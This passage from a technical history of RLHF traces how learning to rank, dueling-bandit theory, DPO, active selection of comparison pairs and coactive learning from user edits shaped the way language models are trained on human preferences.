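Comparisons also provide information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that preferences provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, and at the three to five seconds per choice reported in 2017, a person could make 720 to 1,200 choices in an hour without a break. Mistakes and predictable answers reduce the information further. Partly for this reason, Ibarz and colleagues added recordings of expert play, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

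OpenAI's experience with language was similar to its experience with robots. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for an absolute number, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful to the learner as numbers. An earlier version of their labelling system used ratings from 1 to 10, which can in principle give more information per answer, but it had several problems.

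- Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the ratings before combining them.
- When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy.
- Ratings drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the texts that the changing policy produced.

Labellers who agree on the order of summaries can still use the rating scale differently, and this matters. If a strict labeller rates three summaries 3, 5 and 7, and a generous one rates them 7, 8 and 9, both would choose the same summary in every comparison. But a model trained on the raw ratings would get contradictory data, because the generous labeller gives the worst summary the same rating that the strict one gives the best.

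The drift resembles the quality-of-context bias that Joachims and colleagues found in clicks in 2005, because in both cases an absolute measure depended on what else was available. Ziegler and colleagues described the drift as a lesson from their own data collection and cited no research on clicks. The simplest explanation is that anyone who collects enough absolute judgments will run into the same problem.

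Labellers still often disagreed after the change to comparisons. When Ziegler and colleagues asked them to choose the best of four texts, two labellers made the same choice 38% of the time for positive style and 46% of the time for summaries. Two of the researchers agreed about 62% and 61% of the time, and random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the task, since summaries might differ in accuracy, grammar and completeness. They suggested that asking people to describe or correct a problem might work better than asking them to compare or rate whole summaries.

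Stiennon and colleagues explained their choice of comparisons in a footnote, citing recent work by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems. When comparing two summaries, their labellers marked from 1 to 9 how confident they were that one was better than the other, but the loss for the reward model used only which summary they preferred.

### The acknowledgement of learning to rank in 2020

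The strongest documented link to search is a sentence by Stiennon and colleagues: "Our reward modeling approach was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cited a 2011 book by Liu for the field as a whole and noted that researchers had applied learning to rank to search results, using either explicit feedback (two papers from 1989 and 1994) or clicks (Joachims's 2002 paper and the 2005 eye-tracking study).

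This statement probably reflects a real debt. It is specifically about the reward model, the part of RLHF that most resembles a ranker, and the authors credited another field when they could have claimed more for themselves. Two of them, Christiano, who led the team, and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper and were well placed to know where the method came from.

The earlier papers make it harder to read the sentence as a history of the method. Six of the eight people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper also co-wrote the 2020 paper, and the 2019 paper already used essentially the same kind of reward model. Neither it nor the 2017 paper cites any research on clicks. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they followed Christiano and colleagues in asking people to pick the best option. If the group had learned the method from research on search engines, it's odd that they didn't acknowledge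 this until 2020.

Stiennon and colleagues didn't cite the RankNet paper, which uses the same loss as they do, although they may have known the method from elsewhere. They did cite Joachims's Ranking SVM paper, which uses a margin instead of the logistic loss, and the eye-tracking study, which is about interpreting clicks, not training a model. They present both papers as examples of an application of learning to rank, which credits the field with developing the approach and the Cornell papers with using it on clicks.

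"Was developed in" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the team learned the approach from that field, or that the field had the approach first. The second reading fits the earlier papers better. It credits search researchers with having already worked out how to learn scores from comparisons, without implying that OpenAI started from their work. An author may have noticed the similarity, or a reviewer may have pointed it out. The published papers can't settle the question, but earlier drafts, the reviews or the authors' recollections could.

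By 2020, OpenAI's researchers knew of Joachims's work and publicly placed their reward model in the same tradition. The citation matters for the later history of RLHF because it let readers of an influential paper find the research on clicks, but it is little evidence of how RLHF began.

In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues also warned that many applications optimize simple measures that only roughly match what their designers want, and gave YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait as an example. They hoped that learning directly from human preferences would help with such problems. So although they placed their reward model in a tradition that includes learning from clicks, they didn't present clicks as an example to follow when collecting feedback.

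### How later authors described the ancestry

The laboratories' accounts of where RLHF came from changed with the task. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues called the 2017 paper the direct predecessor of their work and referred readers to a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning by Wirth and others for the wider background. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues named earlier work on training summarizers with human feedback as the most directly related. They described the 2017 and 2018 experiments with games and robots only as "a related line of research", even though their team leader was the first author of the 2017 paper. These accounts are meant to help readers place a new result, and they aren't reliable histories of how an idea spread.

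In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic placed their work mainly among research on language models. In their discussion of related work, they singled out OpenAI's summarization research for finding large improvements over imitating human examples. They also mentioned the 2018 Atari paper and T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked examples of behaviour, but they didn't discuss search engines or dueling bandits there.

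Yet one of their methods resembles Joachims's use of clicks. Labelled comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues first trained their preference models (their name for reward models) on millions of pairs of texts from public websites, each with a better and a worse text. They used Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that had reverted suspected vandalism. They then trained the models further on much smaller sets of comparisons, usually thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

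The Wikipedia data, at least, count as implicit feedback, because an editor who undoes vandalism wants to repair the article, not to answer a researcher's question. As with clicks, researchers made training pairs from a by-product of ordinary activity.

Askell and colleagues also found that converting each ranked pair into two labeled pairs worked better than training on the original rankings. If text A was better than text B, the model was trained to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and to score B higher with "bad" than with "good". This improved accuracy on later tasks by about five percentage points when the model had 500 new pairs to learn from, and by about two points when it had 5,000. They reasoned that a model trained on one website's rankings has to unlearn part of that order before it can learn another, while the labels leave the scores more flexible.

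This step has no equivalent in Ranking SVM, where the clicks came from the same kind of search that the ranker had to improve. Anthropic's researchers used one group of people's behaviour to prepare a model for judging a different task. They also described a preference model's output as an "Elo-like score", the same comparison with chess that Christiano and colleagues had made in 2017.

The similar vocabulary isn't surprising, because some of the same people were involved, and much of what colleagues teach one another about a method never appears in a reference list. Tom Brown, a co-author of the 2017 and 2019 papers, helped to lead Anthropic's technical work on the project. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on answering questions using a web browser, acknowledges Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Jan Leike and Daniel Ziegler for discussions. Leike had co-written the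 2017 and 2018 papers, and Ziegler was the first author of the 2019 paper.

This also limits what the missing citations can show about the Cornell work. One member of such a group might have heard about dueling bandits in a lecture or conversation and mentioned the idea to the others. But the acknowledgements in *WebGPT* and in the papers by Christiano, Ibarz, Ziegler and Stiennon and their colleagues include none of the main Cornell researchers on clicks and dueling bandits. Undocumented influence remains possible, but these papers contain no evidence of it.

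Theorists later drew the connection more explicitly. Swamy and colleagues published a table of RLHF methods that includes both Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, from 2009, and the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. The table groups methods by how they work, so it doesn't show that the earlier one influenced the later one. Christiano and colleagues named different predecessors when they published their method.

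## How dueling-bandit theory was applied to RLHF

Christiano and colleagues did not cite dueling bandits when they introduced their method, but it addresses much the same problem. From about 2020, theorists applied dueling-bandit theory to reinforcement learning from preferences, and later to language models. They proved limits on how many comparisons a learner needs, and they ran experiments on which answers people should compare, with conflicting results.

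### Prompts as contexts and answers as arms

Collecting comparisons for RLHF closely resembles a contextual dueling bandit.

| Dueling bandit | Search engine | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user's query | The prompt |
| Arms | Rankers | Possible answers |
| Duel | An interleaved list | A pair of answers sent to a labeller |
| Result | Which ranker gets more clicks | Which answer the labeller prefers |

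*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) defines this version formally. In each round, the learner chooses a context and two arms, and a labeller, who may be a person or a simulator, picks the better arm. The labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores unknown to the learner. Unlike a search engine, which has to take whatever queries its users type, the learner also chooses which prompts to have labelled.

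### Where the two problems differ

Regret matters less in RLHF than in search, because labellers are paid to read bad answers too. A company that buys 50,000 comparisons and then releases a model to millions of people cares mainly about the final model. The better measure for RLHF is therefore the number of comparisons needed to find a policy whose expected reward is within a small distance ε of the best.

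The two goals can conflict. An algorithm that keeps strong regret low ends up mostly comparing the best arm with itself, which gives no new information. Regret matters again if a system keeps learning from its users after release. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) treats training and deployment as separate stages.

RLHF also has far more arms than a typical dueling-bandit problem. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained chose each piece of text from a vocabulary of 50,257, and its summaries could be 75 pieces long, so a single post had more than 10<sup>352</sup> possible summaries. The bound that Dudík and colleagues proved for contextual dueling bandits grows with the square root of the number of actions, so here it is too large to guarantee anything. A prompt may also get only one comparison, far too few to find its best answer by trial and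 error.

Theorists get around this by assuming that similar answers have similar scores, for example because every score is a weighted sum of the same *d* features. The learner then estimates *d* weights instead of a separate value for every answer. Experimenters usually generate a short list of answers and let the algorithm choose from it.

The third difference is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a dueling bandit with a Condorcet winner, the best policy always chooses that arm. In RLHF, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

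$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's score is higher by 1. Labellers then prefer B 73% of the time, so B is the Condorcet winner. With β set to 1, the best policy under the penalty still gives B only 23% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives B more than 99.9% of the time. In dueling-bandit theory, the first policy would add regret at the same rate forever.

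The penalty can also express part of the researchers' goal. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, they asked labellers to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test, they removed the penalty and used a program to score how positive the text was, and the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The arm that wins the most duels may therefore be one nobody would want to use.

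### Collecting comparisons during training or in batches

OpenAI and DeepMind ran into the exploration problem in their experiments, though they did not describe it in terms of dueling bandits. A reward model learns only from behaviour that people have compared. As the policy changes, it produces new behaviour that the reward model may score inaccurately.

This caused the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. A program made the comparisons in these tests, so human error wasn't the cause. In their main experiments, they collected comparisons throughout training, but fewer as it went on. The reward model needed many early to give the policy a good start, and some later to keep up as the policy changed.

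Ziegler and colleagues also collected comparisons as they trained. They retrained the reward model 19 times during training and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for labellers. Halfway through a run, they had collected three-quarters of the comparisons planned beyond the initial set. They compared the results with those of a model trained on the same number of comparisons, all between texts from the original language model.

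| Task | Preferred the model trained with new comparisons (%) |
|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64 |
| News summaries | 65 |
| Positive style | 50 |
| Descriptive style | 52 |

The 71% usually quoted for Reddit summaries comes from the paper's introduction, but the results table gives 64%. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only two training runs. In the same table, a Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 comparisons lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of cases. More data probably didn't make the model worse, so two runs can apparently differ this much by chance.

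New comparisons brought no benefit on the style tasks, where 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000. Exploration seems to matter more when the policy moves into territory that the first comparisons didn't cover.

Collecting comparisons continuously was also hard to manage. Data collection, reward-model training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in one stopped the others. Quality control was even harder, because by the time Scale AI, which supplied the labels, identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for their main failure, the summarizers that copied whole sentences, and planned to collect comparisons in batches instead.

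In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues switched from continuous collection to large batches. They sent each batch of comparisons to labellers, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. They called this "offline", but later batches included summaries from newer policies, so the reward model still got some information about new behaviour. They also trained and supervised their labellers much more closely. Because they made both changes together, their better results don't show that batches are as good as continuous collection.

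Ziegler and colleagues had noted that batches suit active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. They pointed to general methods, such as choosing examples a model is uncertain about, and didn't mention dueling-bandit algorithms.

### From dueling bandits to whole courses of behaviour

A bandit algorithm makes one choice per round, but reinforcement learning also covers sequences in which each choice changes the situation, as in walking or playing a game. Theorists had to extend dueling bandits to such sequences before applying them to RLHF.

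Dueling Posterior Sampling, by Ellen Novoseller, Yisong Yue and others, was an early attempt, and appeared in its final form in 2020. The learner tries a task twice, and a person says which try was better. The learner's average regret falls to zero in the long run, but the proof does not bound its regret after a fixed number of rounds. Swamy and colleagues note that the method also assumes an underlying reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

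*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes another approach, which Xu and others proposed in 2020. It used an existing dueling-bandit algorithm as a component, so it also needed strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, the assumptions Yue and colleagues had made in 2009.

Pacchiano and colleagues proved regret limits for any number of rounds. In each round, the learner runs two policies once each and finds out which attempt won. If *s*(π) is a policy's average score and π* is the best policy, the regret after *T* rounds is

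$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2s(\pi^*) - s(\pi_t^1) - s(\pi_t^2)}{2}$$

If the best policy scores 10 and the two chosen policies score 8 and 5, the round adds 3.5, the average of the two gaps. Yue and Joachims averaged the same way in 2011, but used chances of winning instead of scores. When the scores are within a small range, the two versions differ by at most a constant factor, so an algorithm that does well on one also does well on the other.

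In *Dueling RL*, the score can depend on a whole attempt and doesn't have to be a sum over its steps. This suits text, because one sentence that contradicts another can spoil a summary. The bound on regret grows with the square root of *T*, but also with the number of possible situations. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, and there are so many possible texts that the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

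In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied learning from a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), their results depend on data that covers the relevant behaviour well.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues asked whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from rewards. A comparison seems to contain less information, since you can work out a comparison from two rewards but not the rewards from one comparison. They proved that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can nevertheless learn from comparisons with no more practice than it needs with rewards, although it also has to collect the comparisons.

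Their method puts an interface between the algorithm and the people. The interface gives the algorithm an estimated reward for each attempt it makes.

1. Make one attempt with a random policy and keep it as a benchmark. Start with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.
2. When the algorithm asks about a new attempt, check how far above or below the benchmark each remaining candidate puts it.
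3. If the candidates nearly agree, return one of their answers without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, have people compare the attempt with the benchmark many times. Convert the share of wins into a difference in reward and return it.
5. Discard the candidates whose predictions fit the results of these comparisons badly.

Suppose the tolerance for disagreement is 0.3. If the remaining candidates all score an attempt between 0.9 and 1.1 above the benchmark, the interface can return 1.0 at once. If their scores range from 0.2 to 1.6 above it, the interface collects human comparisons between the attempt and the benchmark. If the attempt wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of about 1, and the interface discards candidates whose scores are too far from 1.

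Measuring rewards relative to the benchmark shifts them all by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Small errors in the estimates don't matter much either, because many standard algorithms tolerate them, and Wang and colleagues show how to adapt the others.

The number of comparisons stays limited because each round of questions rules out candidates. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, only about *d* attempts can be truly surprising before the answers to the rest follow from what the interface already knows. The total number of comparisons is at most on the order of

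$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

leaving out logarithms. Here *g* is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. One factor of *d* comes from the number of attempts that people have to judge and the other from how many times they judge each one. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts the algorithm makes, so it can go on practising without needing more labels.

The remaining term, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into chances of winning. The logistic curve flattens quickly as the difference grows. If rewards can differ by up to 1, α is about 0.2 and 1/α² is 26. If they can differ by up to 10, α is about 0.00005 and 1/α² is nearly 500 million. An attempt that is better by 10 wins almost every comparison, but so does one that is better by 9, so it takes an enormous number of comparisons to tell them apart.

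Wang and colleagues also prove that some noise in people's choices is necessary. Suppose one action always leads to a fair result, while another leads to a good or a bad result with equal probability. If people always choose the better of two results, the learner can infer their order but not whether the fair result is closer to the good one or the bad one, so it can't determine which action is better on average. The method also requires the exact curve that links rewards to choices, because without it a 73% win rate could mean a small difference in reward or a large one.

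So RLHF needs no more practice than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it needs little labelling. For a small problem with 1,000 combinations of situation and action and ten steps per attempt, the formulas allow over a thousand times as many comparisons as attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the interface can require many comparisons, and give a more specialized algorithm that needs fewer.

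They contrast their method with that of Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a reward model before running reinforcement learning. Without good initial data, collecting enough examples to train such a model would be at least as hard as the original problem. OpenAI had an easier task because its starting model already wrote plausible answers.

Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner when preferences form cycles. If people judge only the final result of each attempt, two copies of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can find such a winner by competing with each other, much as in Sparring.

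Wang and colleagues trace the assumption of a hidden utility to Yue and Joachims's 2009 paper on dueling bandits, and cite the 2014 paper by Ailon, Karnin and Joachims as an earlier reduction from preferences to rewards. They describe a dueling bandit as a special case of preference-based reinforcement learning in which each attempt has only one step.

### Direct Preference Optimization and fixed data

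While theorists worked on how to collect comparisons, a simpler way of training on existing ones became popular. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

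*Z*(*x*) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so *Z*(*x*) cancels out. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{winner}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{winner}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{loser}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{loser}} \mid x)} \right)$$

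This is the logistic loss, with the change in an answer's probability as its score. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, and β is 0.1, the difference in score is 0.139. The model then gives the labeller's choice a probability of 53%, up from 50% at the start. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF.

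Rafailov and colleagues discuss contextual dueling bandits and the von Neumann winner in their related-work section. They explain that this research doesn't quite fit because a dueling-bandit learner gets its labels as it goes along, while people training language models usually have a fixed set of comparisons. Their method comes from the penalized objective that Ziegler and colleagues, among others, had used, which isn't part of dueling-bandit theory. The passage therefore shows that they knew the theory, but not that they built on it.

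DPO still treats a whole answer as a single choice. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) notes that DPO stays entirely within the contextual-bandit setting, and derives a version that treats each piece of text as a separate step.

### Experiments on choosing which pairs to label

In standard RLHF, the pairs of answers that people compare are sampled at random from a model. Many pairs are uninformative because the answers are nearly the same or the reward model can already predict which one a person will prefer. Algorithms that choose pairs more carefully could reduce the number of labels needed, which matters most when each label requires an expert. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives medical assistance as an example.

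To choose well, the algorithm needs to know how uncertain its reward estimates are. A common solution, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is to train an ensemble of reward models. A label would be informative where the models disagree. An early method, from *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), kept an ensemble of language models and drew one at random for each prompt to write both answers, a form of Thompson sampling.

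Theoretical work on the same question often made stronger assumptions. Mehta and others (2023) and Das and others (2024) treated the choice of pairs as a contextual dueling bandit and proved guarantees for their algorithms. Both assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues is too simple for language models. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, but its experiments used artificial functions and left language models to future work.

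*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) tested double Thompson sampling, which picks each of the two arms with a separate random draw. Combined with a network that represents uncertainty, the method reached high performance with far fewer queries than the standard practice of sampling pairs without regard to how informative they might be.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich found the opposite in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 language models answer each prompt and used nine methods to choose two answers to compare. They then used each method's data to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, first averaged over four tests of abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, and then on a test of reward models.

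| Method | Pair it chooses | Trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain result | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
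| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer and a small one's | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. When used to choose pairs for DPO, all three did worse than random choice, by more than the 0.008 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as intended, but compared them with other good answers, and DPO learned little from the small differences.

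The Bradley–Terry model may explain why clear comparisons are more useful than close ones in DPO training. If two answers score 3.0 and 2.9, the better one wins only 52% of comparisons, so the label is almost random. If they score 3 and 0, the label is right 95% of the time. At the start of training, the language model predicts an even chance for every pair, so a clear comparison changes it as strongly as a close one and is much more likely to change it in the right direction.

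DRTS and DeltaUCB, the researchers' own methods, look for large gaps instead. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from these methods than with 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the dueling-bandit methods. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match their score with the full original data set, a much smaller reduction in data.

These savings were measured with simulated labels. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. Human labellers make different mistakes from a language model. The method also needs 30 models to answer every prompt, so it saves money only when labels cost more than computing.

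DeltaQwen had the highest average in the first test without using a judge. It assumed that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer was better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. On familiar tasks, a reliable gap in quality may therefore matter more than the labels. But DeltaQwen did badly for reward models and with two alternatives to DPO. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better with those alternatives than with DPO, though only on large data sets, so the failure of the bandit methods depends partly on how the final model is trained.

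*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a larger reduction in the number of labels needed. The system updates both the reward model and the language model as choices come in, and selects comparisons that are likely to be informative. Using Google's Gemma models, it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also expect a million labels to be enough to match standard RLHF trained on a billion, but this extrapolates to about 50 times as many labels as they used for the tenfold reduction.

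The choice of comparisons is only one source of the tenfold saving. The new system also learned continuously, while the standard one learned from a fixed data set, and the new system added a small positive amount to each reward signal during training. The result shows that a leading laboratory has tested this kind of exploration on language models, but not that any commercial product uses it. OpenAI and DeepMind's simpler attempts in 2017 and 2018 had brought little benefit.

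### Researchers who worked in both fields

Yisong Yue is the clearest example of a researcher who went from dueling bandits to RLHF. He introduced dueling bandits with Joachims and others in 2009 and later worked on Dueling Posterior Sampling. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024) also cites a 2017 paper he co-wrote on duels among more than two arms, and a 2020 paper with Novoseller and others on using preferences to adjust an exoskeleton's gait. Aadirupa Saha, a co-author of *Dueling RL*, had published several papers on dueling bandits and later joined Apple's machine learning research group.

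Joachims's link to the theory of RLHF is less direct. Wang and colleagues built on the same idea as the reduction he published with Ailon and Karnin, but none of those three was among Wang's coauthors.

Rémi Munos is the most interesting case for whether dueling-bandit research influenced RLHF, because he worked on dueling bandits before the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. He co-wrote the 2013 paper on RUCB and led the 2023 work on Nash learning from human feedback. But he is neither an author of the 2017 paper nor among the people thanked in it for reading drafts.

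## Learning from the behaviour of chat assistants' users

Early RLHF relied on paid labellers to compare outputs. A chat assistant also has ordinary users, who react to its answers for their own reasons, much as people searching the web click on results. OpenAI and Meta have both trained models on such reactions, and both had problems. Joachims helped develop a theory of this kind of feedback in 2012 and applied it to language models in 2024.

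### Thumbs, edits and complaints

Users of a chat assistant can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, ask for another answer, edit a draft, complain in their next message, or choose between two answers side by side. Edits and complaints are implicit feedback, because the user only wants a better text. A side-by-side choice is close to a labeller's task, except that the user wrote the question. Thumbs ratings fall in between, because they are optional but users who give them intend to judge the answer.

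*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. It used the language model GPT-4o to sort the messages into five types.

| Type of message | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1 |
| New request | 40.4 |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5 |
| The same request again, without feedback | 4.8 |
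| Praise | 1.3 |

More than a quarter of the messages contained a hint about what to change, while only one in 80 expressed satisfaction. A new request is hard to interpret, because the user may have got what she wanted or given up. The same problem arises when a search gets no clicks.

### Coactive learning

Someone who edits a draft fixes what bothers them and stops, so the result is rarely the best possible text. Coactive learning assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft, whereas a model that learned to copy the edited version would treat it as ideal. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes coactive learning as a series of rounds.

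1. The system receives a context *x*, such as a search query, and presents its best guess *y*, such as a ranking.
2. The user responds with an improved version, *ȳ*.
3. The system treats *ȳ* as preferred to *y* and updates itself.

A user can supply an improved version without writing it out. If a search engine shows A, B, C, D and she clicks on B and D, the system can infer that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. In a dueling bandit the system picks both arms, but here the user supplies one of them.

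Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, scores each option with a weighted sum of features, as Ranking SVM does, and presents the option with the highest score. After each round it changes the weights by the difference in features:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

Suppose a system drafts replies to customers and uses two features, whether the reply apologizes (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. Both weights start at 0. The system drafts 200 words without an apology, and an employee cuts the draft to 100 words and adds an apology. The features change from (0, 2) to (1, 1), and adding this change to the weights makes them 1 and −1. A 100-word reply with an apology now scores 0, and a 200-word reply without one scores −2.

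How fast the system learns depends on how much users improve its output. If *U* is the user's hidden utility and *y*\* is the best possible output, Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that

$$U(\bar{y}_t) - U(y_t) \ge \alpha \big( U(y^*_t) - U(y_t) \big) - \xi_t$$

If a draft is worth 4, the best reply is worth 10 and the edited one is worth 7, the edit closes half the gap and α is 0.5. The slack ξ allows for edits that help less than this or make things worse. Regret is the average gap between the best output and the one the system showed, and after *T* rounds it is at most

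$$\frac{1}{\alpha T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R \lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{T}}$$

Here *R* is the maximum size of the feature lists, and ‖*w*\*‖ is the size of the user's true weights. The proof starts from the fact that the system always shows the option it scores highest, so each update points away from its current weights or at right angles to them. The weights therefore grow slowly, to a size of at most 2*R*√*T*. But every real improvement by the user moves them in the direction of the true weights. If users kept making large improvements, the weights would have to grow faster than they can, so the improvements must shrink on average. Apart from the slack, each improvement is at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks too.

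If there is no slack, halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. Under the guarantee for Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, it takes 16 times as many, because that algorithm has to try random directions, while a coactive learner relies on the user to look for something better. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√*T* rate in general.

To check that clicks improve rankings, they went back to 16 students from the second phase of the Cornell eye-tracking study. They took the first ranking a student saw for each question and moved to the top every result the student had clicked on, including results from reworded searches. According to the judges' assessments, the new ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. Most of the rest were unchanged because the student had clicked on only the top result or on nothing. The method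 also worked for students who saw swapped or reversed results.

### Edited drafts as training data

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, including Joachims, replaced the weighted sum with a language model in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024). Their algorithm, CoRLL, shows the user a draft, receives the edited version, and makes a DPO update with the edited version preferred to the draft.

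Collecting edits from people would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the user with an "expert" language model that they had trained on existing human preferences for the same task. In the main version, the expert wrote five alternatives to each draft, and the simulated user returned the one that improved on the draft the least. In another version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time).

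For comparison, they trained models in the usual RLHF way, with the simulated user choosing between two of the model's own answers. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the model it had started from. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model.

| Task | Slightly improved drafts (%) | Improved drafts with errors (%) | Choices between two answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts (7 billion parameters) | 67 | 67 | 56 |
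| Helpful assistant (13 billion parameters) | 59 | 59 | 54 |

The model learned even from rewrites of only the last five tokens of a summary. In the column with errors, the user returned one of five versions even when none was better than the draft. Late in training, more than 35% of the preferences for summaries and more than 45% of those for the assistant were wrong.

This tolerance for errors may not carry over to real users. When all five alternatives were worse than the draft, the simulated user returned the best of them, which kept its mistakes as small as possible. A real user might make a larger mistake, such as deleting a correct fact. Coactive learning also had an advantage because its alternatives came from an expert model that already knew the task, while the usual method could choose only among the learner's own answers. Tucker and colleagues regard this as the point of their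 method, because a user who edits a draft shows the model something it might not have tried. They add that companies will seldom have to choose between the two kinds of feedback, because edits come from applications where people are editing anyway.

Evidence from human editors is harder to find. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes a system that infers a user's preferences from edits to its drafts, but its tests also used a simulated user, GPT-4.

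### Training on follow-up messages

Most people who want a better answer ask for one instead of rewriting the one they got. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a simple way to use these requests. The language model rereads an old conversation, labels the user's reply to an answer as positive, neutral or negative feedback, and learns from the labels, though these leave out most of what the user wrote.

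Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used the content of users' follow-up messages for training. When a user asked for more statistics, for example, they had the model revise its answer and treated the revision as preferred to the original. They also had the model summarize each user's tastes from earlier conversations and used the summary in training. The method resembles coactive learning, except that the model writes the improved version and the user never confirms that it is better.

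The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and had another language model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Before this training, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on revisions that followed users' requests raised this to 52.0%, and training on answers rewritten without those requests raised it to 46.3%, so much of the gain didn't depend on what users had asked for. Ten people also compared the model before and after training, using the summaries of users' tastes, and preferred the trained version about 73% of the time.

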